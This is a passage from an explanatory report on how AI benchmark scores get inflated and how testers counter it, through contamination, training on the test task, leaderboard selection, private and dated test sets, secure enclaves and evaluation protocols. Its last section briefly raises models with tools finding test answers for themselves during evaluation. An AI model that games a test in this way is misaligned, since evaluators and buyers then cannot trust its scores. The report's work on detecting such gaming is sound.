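This suggests that M3.1 Flash had memorised that question, but MiniMax could have found it in the public set, so the result is no evidence that the company took the private questions. The trial also used only one question, and a model can misread a small change to a familiar question without having trained on the benchmark.

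The rise in the index could also have other causes. M3 attempted only 30.9% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 15.0% of the total right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so a successor that declined fewer questions might get more right without knowing more. The index also combines several tests, and M3.1 Flash may have improved on the others. *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax surpasse* reports that, in MiniMax's own results, M3.1 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by 62.2 to 50.3 on a test of office automation. TecnoAndroid treats the theory as unconfirmed and reports no reply from MiniMax.

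Artificial Analysis could test the charge much better than an outsider can. It could compare M3.1 Flash's accuracy on the private questions sent to MiniMax in June with its accuracy on equally hard questions written since. A large drop on the new questions would be strong evidence for the charge, provided other companies' models didn't show a similar drop. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience includes both retained and new questions, so Artificial Analysis already has both kinds. M3.1 Flash is now an open model, so Artificial Analysis could run it on its own computers without showing MiniMax the new questions.

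The overall index isn't enough to tell whether a model was trained on the test. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax* gives M3.1 Flash 29 points and M3 19 on the newest version of the index. The newer model is still well ahead after the change of questions, but AA-Omniscience accounts for only 15% of the total, and eight other tests make up the rest.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on the kind of task in the benchmark, without using any of the benchmark's items. If the benchmark is multiple-choice, the developer might add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this *training on the test task* and don't consider it cheating. Such training may teach the model something useful, but it makes comparisons unfair because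 some models get much more of it than others.

The researchers compared more than fifty base models, which developers haven't yet turned into chatbots. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those released after November 2023 did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using multiple-choice questions for MMLU and maths problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. The older models apparently had much of the necessary ability already but had been trained less on this kind of task.

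Giving two models the same preparation for a test can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 60%, but after the same extra training, A scores 72% and B scores 74%. A's original lead was then poor evidence that its developer had found a better way to train models. Hardt's doubts about modern benchmark rankings, described at the start of the report, rest largely on this problem.

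The remedy is harder to apply to the models most people use. Testers need permission to train each model, which many companies don't give. They also need enough suitable practice material, which is easy to find for school maths but expensive to produce for long office projects. Extra training also won't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the actual test items, so testers still have to check for leaks.

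Equal preparation is best for researchers who want to compare training methods. For a buyer who will use a model as sold, the score without the extra training is more useful, provided the test resembles her work. If one model checks invoices better because its developer trained it on thousands of them, she has no reason to discount that advantage.

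## Repeated attempts, selective submission and leaderboards

A developer can overfit a test without seeing its items, because every published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who keeps the changes that score well gradually builds that information into the model.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at the task. For example, a test might have 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the attacker might be allowed to submit any number of answer lists and see the score of each.

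1. She submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, typically within about 0.8 points.
2. She throws away the lists that scored below 50%. The 500 or so that remain average about 50.6%, purely by luck.
3. For each question, she picks the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

On any one question, each remaining list is slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined list gets about 61% of the questions right, but it would get 50% on new ones. The gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions.

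Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but that doesn't stop the attack, which works even if the published scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 points here. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and it chooses the winners using data that it doesn't use for the public leaderboard. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still be inflated.

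### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder mechanism*, changes a team's published score only when a new submission beats it by more than a set margin. It then rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% still appears as 70%, so the team can't tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. The published score can also improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes.

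With a suitable margin, the guarantee is that the gap between the published score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far is very likely to stay below a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if the team designs every submission using all the earlier scores. The constant is unspecified, so the formula gives the way the error grows but not its size. On a 4,000-question test, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the attack on an ordinary leaderboard about ten times as effective, but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 13%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version whose error shrinks faster as the test gets longer.

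A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own, based on the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This version kept the published score close to the true score under the attack. They then reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. The Ladder therefore seems to do little harm to honest competitors, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the rerun is not evidence that the Ladder reduces overfitting.

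A team can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

### Picking the best of 27

Selection can inflate a score even if the developer learns nothing from the feedback. Suppose a company has 27 equally good variants of a model, tests each once, and publishes only the highest score. If the scores have independent errors, the published score will be about two standard errors above the model's true accuracy on average. On a 1,000-item test at 70% correct, the standard error is about 1.45 points, so the company can expect to publish a score of 72.9% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

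| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points on this test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, so a limit of ten would still allow three-quarters of it.

The errors are rarely independent, because the variants answer the same items and tend to fail the same hard ones. If any two of the 27 variants disagree on 15% of the items, rather than the 42% expected under independence, the excess falls to about 1.7 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest scorer may actually be the best. The company can retest the winner on fresh items to find out how much of its lead was luck, and a buyer can ask whether the company did so.

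### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to the site type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

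Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find private variants, they collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and looked at how the models answered questions about their identity. Google had 10 private variants in that period, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

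Providers could test several variants and publish only the best result. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained and relied on simulations and a small experiment. The simulations are weak evidence. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes come in.

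An eleven-point gain is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. A much larger gain is possible only if voters really prefer some variants to others. LMArena thinks it is good for the site to help companies find their best model. But the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other work, and a company that tried 27 variants has an advantage over one that tried a single model.

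The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can take advantage of noise if it can choose which score to publish. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

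### Unequal access to the questions

A company whose models take part in more contests sees more of the questions people ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of all contests. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

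The questions are useful because visitors repeat them. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena prompts and replies making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as judge. The copies' win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with the 30% mix and 49.9% with the 70% mix. Their MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the 70% mix.

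The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the figure doesn't measure how much a model would gain on the live site. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena-like questions. The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look, because a model can become a better conversational assistant without getting better at multiple-choice exams.

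LMArena also disputed the figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data, which it put at 40.9%. The two sides mostly agree once they use the same categories, since the published paper puts the combined share of open-weight and fully open-source models at 38.6%.

Retiring models can distort the ranking too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. If visitors start asking more programming questions, a retired model that was good at programming can't benefit, but its old results still affect the ratings of the models it faced. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order.

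### What the Arena changed

Arena (formerly LMArena) has since adopted some of the paper's five recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the provider |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several, within the system's capacity |
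| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | The policy has no such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after its release. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck. If the old votes stay in the average, 3,000 new ones would cut an 11-point excess to about 5.5 points. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that voters liked best.

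### Why image rankings survived

For almost a decade, researchers repeatedly used the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, often tuning their models directly on the test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect by building new test sets from the same image sources, using the same labelling instructions. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

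The order of the models barely changed. The top model on the old test dropped to third on the new one, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was 64th on both. A model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so models with 70% and 80% on the old test would get 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 11.1.

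Later models lost less than earlier ones. If overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost more, since their developers had more previous results to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the old ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images.

Repeated testing may have done so little damage because developers mostly used the test to check whether a new model clearly beat the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that people who do this are in effect following the Ladder's rule. The number of possible answers also matters. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias from reusing a test shrinks as this number grows. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the attack on yes-or-no questions is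 a poor guide to what happened there.

### Can rankings of language models be trusted?

In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published in October 2026, Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models. Scores change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but rankings often stay the same. His essay of the same name describes a test in which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

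The evidence for current language models is weaker. Talwar (2026) notes in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that scores on the old maths test GSM8K still correlate with scores on GSM1k, its newly written counterpart, so contamination hasn't destroyed the ranking of models on GSM8K. But the designs compared on ImageNot were all trained on the same data, while companies prepare their language models for tests to very different degrees. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same preparation, the newer models' lead on two benchmarks largely disappeared. Hardt recommends preparing models equally in this way, but outsiders can't do this with most closed models.

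When a benchmark ranks models by their average place across several tasks, adding new models can also reverse the order of existing ones. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A comes first when only these two are ranked. Then two weak models join, and both happen to beat A on the third task. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67, so B takes the lead. Averaging raw scores avoids this reversal but gives more influence to tasks on which scores differ widely.

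Language-model judges can also distort a ranking, because they tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a sample of human judgements, but Hardt says that when the tested models are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

Hardt's argument therefore holds only partly for language models. A large lead that persists across several tests and harnesses is good evidence that one model is better than another at that kind of work, but a lead of a few places on one leaderboard could easily come from selection, unequal preparation or the choice of competitors.

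Deciding whether a model is good enough requires an accurate score, and even a perfect ranking can't replace it. Talwar distinguishes comparing models from estimating how well one model performs on the work it will do. An accountancy firm that wants to let a model pay invoices unsupervised has to know how often the model will pay a wrong one, because even the best model available may make too many mistakes.

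## Keeping test items secret or replacing them

A score is accurate only if the model hasn't already learned the answers to the test items. Builders can hide the items from developers or replace them faster than developers can train on them. Both methods cost money, and both have failed in practice.

### ARC-AGI's three test sets

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

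The second version, from 2025, has three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' servers receive the puzzles. It keeps the private set for a competition on Kaggle, where entrants submit programs that Kaggle runs without an internet connection.

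The private set is safer, but it can't be used to test the strongest models, because their developers won't share them and they wouldn't fit on the computers Kaggle provides. The semi-private set can, as long as ARC Prize trusts the companies not to keep the puzzles. A large gap between a model's public and semi-private scores would suggest that it had trained on the public puzzles. But with 120 puzzles in each set, a model that solves about half of them could show a gap of up to 13 points by chance.

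Even the offline set leaked a little information through its scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that four competitions used the same 100 private puzzles from the first version, and that entrants had received as many as 10,000 scores on them. Those scores gave entrants plenty of opportunity to overfit.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on the public puzzles or making thousands of similar ones. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model had evidently learned about the format in training. The puzzles are supposed to test how well a model handles something new, but familiarity with the format may raise its score even on the private ones.

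### Blind testing by a third party

In its AITE programme, NIST acts as a neutral body between the people who supply test data and the people who build models. According to NIST (2026), a laboratory or company can submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else has access to, and NIST measures leading models on them. Developers volunteer their models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST publishes the scores under each model's name, with measures of uncertainty.

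The programme launched in July 2026 with three tests that combine images and text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. Data like these are expensive to collect, and their owners may not want to publish them, so some benchmarks could not exist without blind testing.

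A web crawler can't collect data that were never online, and a developer who hands over a model never sees the questions. But the developer has to trust NIST with the model. If NIST instead sent its questions to the developer's own servers, the developer could keep the model private but could also see the questions. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the programme protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It is too early to tell whether this will satisfy the leading companies, since AITE launched with results for only one model, an open-source example from autumn 2025.

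Data providers are another possible source of leaks, since a company that supplied a dataset and also entered a model would already know the answers. Outside researchers can't check the secret data for wrong labels, so they depend on NIST and the provider to find them. NIST warns that results on so few datasets shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

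### Artificial Analysis goes mostly private

Artificial Analysis has increased the weight of private test sets in its index in steps. In version 4.2, from September 2026, they accounted for 40% of the index's weight, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as double their share in version 4.1. Version 5 followed in October and was, according to Artificial Analysis, the first to rely mostly on private datasets. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that they now account for 60% of the weight.

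Some private tests are more secret than others. Artificial Analysis uses 657 non-public tasks for AutomationBench, which covers work across several business apps. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, only the solutions are hidden. This is easy to do and keeps crawlers from collecting the solutions, but a company can pay physicists to work them out.

The best closed model led the best open one by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 points on version 5. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, takes this as a sign that the new index has removed points that open models gained from tuning on public questions. But version 5 also gives much more weight to agent tasks, which could widen the gap without any contamination. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models already available for download scored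 32 points, 26 behind the leader.

When Artificial Analysis tests a model that only the company behind it can run, the private items still reach that company's servers, which is how the suspicion about MiniMax arose. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its own private test, AA-Briefcase, along with its prompts and grading instructions. Buyers can use these to judge whether the tasks resemble their work, but not whether the hidden marking schemes are correct.

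### Encryption and secure hardware

The simplest form of encryption is to publish the test file encrypted, with the key alongside it. Web crawlers then collect only unreadable text, while researchers can open the file in seconds. Talwar mentions this among the remedies that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. It keeps test items from entering training data by accident, but a developer who wants the answers can also use the key, and anyone could post a decrypted copy.

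More elaborate methods are meant for cases where the tester and the AI company don't trust each other. If the tester sends questions to the company, the company sees the test, and if the company sends its model to the tester, the model could be stolen. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computing, argues in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that every earlier evaluation had made one side take such a risk.

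A *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the owner isn't supposed to be able to read, can protect both sides:

1. The company and the tester agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave produces a cryptographic proof that it is running exactly that program.
3. The company sends its model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted, and the enclave unlocks them.
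4. Only the agreed result, such as a score, leaves the enclave.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues from OpenMined, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute work on this approach in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The US government's CAISI teamed up with OpenMined in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, and NIST's *Announcement* describes research into testing systems whose data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The agreement is to do research and doesn't yet protect any particular benchmark.

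An enclave's security depends on its hardware. In 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a tester should be wary of an enclave in the company's own data centre.

*Homomorphic encryption* does not need special hardware because the computer calculates directly on encrypted data. Chandran and colleagues, whom Talwar cites, designed a method of this kind for testing a model on hidden items. Such calculations are far slower than ordinary ones, so they are hard to use with large language models.

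### Items that a model can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want benchmark builders to publish tests in a form that is useless for training. Researchers can do something similar with images by adding noise that people can't see but that disrupts learning. This doesn't work well for text, because paraphrasing removes the noise and keeps the meaning.

Their proposal relies on a difference between how language models learn and how they answer. When a model reads a question, it calculates numbers for each word fragment and stores some of them in a *key–value cache*, so that it doesn't have to reread the question while it writes. To start answering, it needs only this cache and one more set of numbers for the last fragment, but to train on the question it needs the fragments themselves, because it learns by predicting each one from those before it. The builders would therefore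 publish the cache, the extra numbers and the correct answer, but not the question.

One model can't directly use another model's numbers, so the builders would prepare the test with a widely used "anchor" model. Evaluators would then translate the numbers for the model they want to test. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple trained layer, with little loss of performance. That is encouraging, but a hard maths question may depend on a single digit, which the translation could lose. A model that differs a lot from the anchor could also score lower just because its translation was worse.

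A more basic problem is that anyone who can run a model on a hidden question can ask it to repeat the question. If the cache contains enough information for a good answer, it may well contain enough to recover the wording. Al-Lawati and colleagues require only that recovery be impractical at scale, but a benchmark may have only a few hundred questions. The files are also large. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per word fragment, so a 500-fragment question would take up 66 megabytes, compared with about two kilobytes as text.

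### The dispute over FrontierMath

Hiding a test from the public doesn't help if the company being tested has a copy. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

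Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Critics drew attention to this in January 2025, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known who was paying. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing this earlier and that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

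There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company with the problems and solutions can gain from them without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model. Outsiders couldn't check whether this had happened or compare FrontierMath's problems with OpenAI's training data.

Epoch responded by setting aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch also tests models itself. If a model does much worse on the held-out problems than on the others, OpenAI's access has probably helped it. But with 50 held-out problems and 250 others, a model that solves a quarter of them could show a gap of up to 13 percentage points by chance.

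Epoch's first independent results were hard to interpret. In April 2025, Epoch found that the released version of o3 scored about 10%, less than half of OpenAI's figure. But OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test, the released model differed from the one tested in December, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. A later comparison on FrontierMath's hardest tier was more useful. Epoch reported in early 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 10 of the 20 whose solutions it didn't have. If leaked solutions had helped the model, it would normally have done better on the first group.

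Anyone can check a public test for wrong answers, but nobody can be sure that a model hasn't trained on it. If the test is private, readers have to trust the owner about who has seen the items and whether the answers are right. Epoch later had to correct many of FrontierMath's problems. Owners can reduce the need for trust by naming their funders and everyone with access, publishing a sample, letting an independent expert check the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing everything once the benchmark is no longer in use. None of this would have exposed the FrontierMath problems still in use to a crawler, and the only drawback of naming the funder at the start might have been losing the funding.

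### Dated items

Builders can use items newer than the model instead of keeping items secret. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests along with their dates, and testers score each model only on problems published after its training data ended. The dates also help detect leaks. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones from the same website, which suggests that it had trained on some of the earlier ones.

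*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of subjects and takes its questions from recent competitions, papers and news articles. Its builders add new questions regularly and wait before publishing the newest ones. They first called the benchmark "contamination-free" and later "contamination-limited". The second term is more accurate because a new contest problem may closely resemble an old one, and a model with web access can look up solutions, which contestants often post soon after the contest.

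Companies don't always state accurately when their training data ended, and they sometimes update a model under the same name. The safest choice is to use only the latest items, but there may be very few. With 60 new problems, the score of a model that solves half has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that constantly changing a benchmark takes a lot of work and makes it hard to track progress over the years. If this year's model scores 60% and last year's scored 50% on different questions, the new questions may have been easier. Testers can check by running the old model on the new questions, unless its developer has withdrawn it.

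### Generated items

A program can produce new test items with almost no human effort. To test invoice checking, it could write an invoice, copy it into a purchase order, and change one price at random. The changed price is the answer, so nobody has to work it out. Talwar's examples include Xie and colleagues' program-generated logic puzzles and Fan and colleagues' regularly updated set of combinatorial problems.

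If a program generates new items for each test, developers can't train on those items beforehand. But anyone who has the program can generate many practice items, and a model trained on them may learn the program's patterns. For example, if the program plants errors only by changing prices, a model could score 100% and still miss a wrong tax rate. Keeping the program secret helps, although a developer can often guess its patterns from a few examples.

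The method also works only for tasks whose answers a program can reliably determine, which excludes most legal advice and business strategy. Rewriting existing items with a language model is more flexible, but Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that it tends to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty.

### Future events and unsolved problems

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) has models estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a share price will rise, and scores them when the outcomes are known. The answers don't exist when the models make their forecasts, so they can't be leaked directly, but the testers have to wait for results. They also need many unrelated events, because a model that gives a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen may still have made a good forecast. If a betting market covers the same event, a model can do well just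 by copying the market's odds.

Unsolved research problems also have no answers to memorise. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and many are still open. Epoch AI added FrontierMath Erdős to its series of maths benchmarks in September 2026.

It is hard to be sure that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but mathematicians had already published those solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than discovering new mathematics.

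Unsolved problems are a poor way to compare ordinary models, since most would score zero. They also have no answer key, so an expert or a proof-checking program has to verify each solution. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem becomes an ordinary item that later models may have trained on. Unsolved problems are best for testing whether a model can do something no person has done, and an accountancy firm does not need to know that.

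### When old items are good enough

Talwar works out when an evaluator can do without secret or new test items. In his setup, the evaluator has a sample of real cases with the correct answers and sees the model's response to each. The developer may have trained the model on the same sample. Talwar assumes nothing about the model, so it could have memorised the whole sample and fail on every other case.

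Talwar proves that she can then evaluate the model accurately only if a small set of inputs covers most of the cases it will handle. A transit agency's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition. If it correctly answers "How much is a monthly pass?", it doesn't matter whether it memorised the answer, because the next passenger will ask the same thing. Removing such questions to avoid contamination would make the test worse.

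Suppose 100 questions make up 90% of what passengers ask, and the ones the chatbot answers correctly make up 86% of what they ask. Its overall accuracy is then between 86% and 96%, depending on how it handles the remaining 10%. Talwar's own method pessimistically counts every input missing from the first part of the sample as a failure.

An evaluator needs more inputs when their probabilities fall more slowly from the most common input to the rarest. In Talwar's power-law example, the *i*-th most common input has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^θ. If θ is greater than 1, the *t* most common inputs leave at most about 1/*t*^(θ−1) of the cases uncovered. With θ = 2, 100 inputs leave at most about 1%. With θ = 1.5, 100 inputs could leave 10%, and getting down to 1% could take 10,000.

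The guarantee also requires a large sample, because the evaluator has to estimate how common each input is. If 100 inputs cover 99% of cases and each has two possible answers, Talwar's formula requires about 190,000 sampled cases to estimate accuracy to within 10 points with 90% confidence. About 150 cases would be enough if the developer had never seen them. A transit agency may be able to take most of the 190,000 from its server logs, since it needs correct answers for only the 100 common questions.

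Some real data are concentrated enough for this. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 different words make up nearly 93% of the total, so a moderately long list of words could cover much of what a program that reads English aloud needs to be tested on. Talwar also cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. This finding is weaker support, because a single task, such as editing a text, covers countless different prompts, and a model that has memorised a good answer to one may do badly on another.

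In open-ended reasoning, almost every question is different. A sample of old legal disputes or research problems includes almost none of the questions a model will be given, so without further assumptions the model's true accuracy could be almost anything. The evaluator therefore needs either new questions or a good reason to believe that the model's skill carries over from the old ones.

New questions can sometimes help even without an answer key. Suppose a tester wants to check a model's answer when it multiplies 128 by 7. She picks a random number, such as 391, asks the model to multiply 519 (128 + 391) and 391 by 7, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the model is usually right on random numbers, repeating this with other numbers will give her the correct value for 128. Talwar uses this old idea from program testing, called a *self-corrector*, to evaluate models with fewer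 labelled items. But few tasks have this kind of structure. If a model gives the same answer for an invoice in two different layouts, it may be making the same mistake twice.

The table compares how well each design blocks four routes by which a score can become inflated.

| Design | Crawlers collect the items | Developer's servers receive the items | Sources or patterns are already familiar | Repeated scores reveal the answers |
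|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private set, run offline | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Semi-private set, tested online | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| Third party runs the model | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open without a limit on entries |
| Locked public file with a key | Accidents blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| Secure enclave | Blocked | Blocked if the hardware is sound | Open | Open without a limit on entries |
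| Items a model can't learn from | Blocked if nobody can recover the text | Blocked if nobody can recover the text | Open | Open |
| Dated items | Blocked until the next training run | Open for later models | Partly blocked | Mostly blocked by new items |
| Generated items | Blocked for new items | Harmless if each item is used once | Open | Mostly blocked by new items |
| Future events | Blocked until the outcome | Harmless before the outcome | Partly blocked | Blocked until the outcome |
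| Unsolved problems | Blocked until someone publishes a solution | Harmless while unsolved | Open if a solution already exists | Blocked while unsolved |

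## Running the test and catching models that cheat

Secret items protect a score only until the test starts. After that, a model with tools may find the answers for itself, and the testers' own settings can change the score a great deal. A careful test goes roughly in this order:

1. Write down the protocol: the items, prompts, settings and grader, and how to count cheating.
2. Adjust the prompts and settings on practice items to elicit the model's best performance.
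3. Choose which tools and websites the model may use, and block the rest.
4. Run a few items, fix whatever breaks, then run the whole test.
5. Read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did.
6. Apply the rule on cheating.
7. Report the score together with the conditions.

### Protocol and practice items

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to mark every model's answers with the same grader and criteria. Whether to use the same prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If an accountancy firm has already written its prompt and wants to know which model handles it best, it should keep the prompt fixed. If it wants to know what each model can do, it should tune the prompt for each one, ideally with equal effort.

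A common and serious mistake is to tune on the same items that produce the final score. The Network suggests splitting the items three ways as a starting point: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With a benchmark of only 200 invoices, this might leave the firm 50 for the final score. At 70% correct, the standard error would then be 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if all 200 were scored. The Network also says that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so the firm could instead tune on 50 invoices and score on 150, for a standard error of 3.7 points.

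The protocol should also record how much reasoning the model may do, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. The company that hosts the model can also affect results, because some hosts compress a model or limit how much text it can read at once. Testers can catch this by comparing a few early results with the developer's published ones.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

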